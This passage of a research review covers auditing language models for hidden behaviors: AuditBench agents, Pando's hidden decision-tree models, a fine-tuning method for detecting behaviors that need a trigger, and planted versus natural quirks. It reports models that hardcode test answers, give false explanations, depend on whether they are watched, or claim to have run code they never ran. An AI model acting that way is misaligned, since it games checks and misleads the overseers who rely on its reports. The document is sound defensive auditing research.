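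An agent can also have the evidence without seeing what it means. For a model that cheats by hardcoding the answers to test cases, one tool reported internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. Agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hardcoded answers. The judge already knew the behavior and only had to recognize evidence for it, which is easier than coming up with the behavior. An auditor who already fears a specific behavior is in a similar position.

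### Which direction the tools work in

The AuditBench agent isn't told the behavior, so it has to begin with forward queries. Text completion and prefilling both give the model inputs and show how it responds. Most of the white-box tools are forward too, since they run the model on 50 fixed prompts and report its internal activity. The success of the generated prompts is therefore evidence that covering more inputs helps when the behavior is unknown.

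The results also show how much a forward query depends on the chosen inputs. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the agent identified the model that defers to users, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For a model that withholds information when users might harm animals, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with Petri's summaries and 60 with chat alone. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they leave out many ordinary topics.

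Once the agent suspects a behavior, it can use inverse queries to generate prompts likely to bring it out, by giving the tools a hint. Sampling user messages can also suggest the triggering situation before the agent knows the behavior. For the model that favors Anthropic's researchers, the sampled messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through chat alone.

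A successful audit often alternates between forward and inverse queries, much as a prover's counterexample leads to a narrower rule. We can't use AuditBench to judge which direction is better, because none of its 13 configurations includes a model like Li and colleagues' investigators, which are trained to elicit named behaviors.

### Recovering the whole rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditing agent can state exactly when a behavior occurs, which is harder than naming the behavior. It uses 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, a model reads ten facts about a car and answers whether to buy it, using one to four of them. The agent sees ten random examples with the model's answers, writes down a rule, and uses it to predict 90 other answers.

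The table shows the agent's accuracy for models not trained to explain themselves. Relevance patching is a white-box method that estimates how much each fact influenced the answer.

| Facts in the hidden rule | Ten examples only | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

The agent had learned little about the four-fact rules, since always giving the more common answer could be right up to 60% of the time. A tree that tests four facts has 16 paths, and ten examples can't cover them all. Relevance patching still helped the agent identify which facts mattered, even when the agent couldn't work out the thresholds. An auditor might learn from this that a model's decision depends on whether anyone is watching, but not what the model does in each case. Apart from relevance patching and a related method, the white-box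 tools added at most about one percentage point.

Some of the models had learned to explain their answers. Reading the explanations raised average accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8% when they were true, but lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1% when they described a false rule. An auditor who relies on a model's self-reports therefore has to know whether that model explains itself truthfully.

The agent in Pando can't choose its examples. Zhong and colleagues suggest allowing this, which would let the agent look for the paths that random examples miss.

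### Detecting a behavior without its trigger

Kane and colleagues propose another way to look for a named behavior, called limited-parameter fine-tuning. It doesn't need a prompt that triggers the behavior. The idea is that a model which already has a hidden behavior should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior, without any trigger.
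2. Briefly train the model on them, adjusting only a random share p of the weights in an adapter.
3. Have a judge score how strongly the model now shows the behavior on new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the adapter's weights, and divide the score from step 3 by the new score.
5. Compare the ratio with that of a control, which can be another model or another behavior.

If training adjusts too few weights, no model learns the behavior, and if it adjusts too many, every model does. The useful range was usually somewhere between 3% and 25% of the weights.

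The method distinguished the five models with a hidden trigger from their controls, which the ten tricks had failed to do. It also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model, even though the training examples showed only related behaviors. For the model skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples contained arguments for rapid deployment and dismissals of safety checks.

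Kane and colleagues also tried it on behavior that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues had used a prompt search and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run. They found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. This fits the search results, although a failed search is weak evidence that the other behaviors are absent.

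This inverse query gives the auditor a reason to suspect the behavior, but it returns neither an input that others can use to verify the behavior nor a description of when it occurs. A negative result doesn't show that the model lacks the behavior. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm, and in one test it failed to identify a model trained to leave tasks unfinished. An auditor could still use the method to decide where a longer prompt search is worthwhile.

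### Planted and natural behaviors

Most of this evidence comes from behavior that researchers planted so that they would know the right answer. Natural behavior may be harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted three harmless habits in small models, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. The training was adjusted so that different versions of a model showed a habit about equally often, but white-box tools still found it much more easily in some versions than in others. The tools often did worse when the habit was mixed into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise. They usually did much worse still on models that learned the habit by imitating another model's responses.

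Planting a behavior can also make it artificially hard to find, because narrow training can damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method that better preserved their general abilities. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates internal activity into words, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail on a benchmark partly because the test model is damaged.

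The success rate on planted behavior could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural behavior. Benchmarks can also mark a correct finding as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent that reports one of those gets no credit.

Researchers could instead test auditing methods on the 1,300 patterns that Chowdhury and colleagues found in unmodified models, and count how many each method rediscovers. This would avoid the artificial training, but nobody knows what else those models do, so an unfamiliar finding could be a false alarm or a discovery. The patterns also came from prompt searches, so they include only behavior that a prompt search can find.
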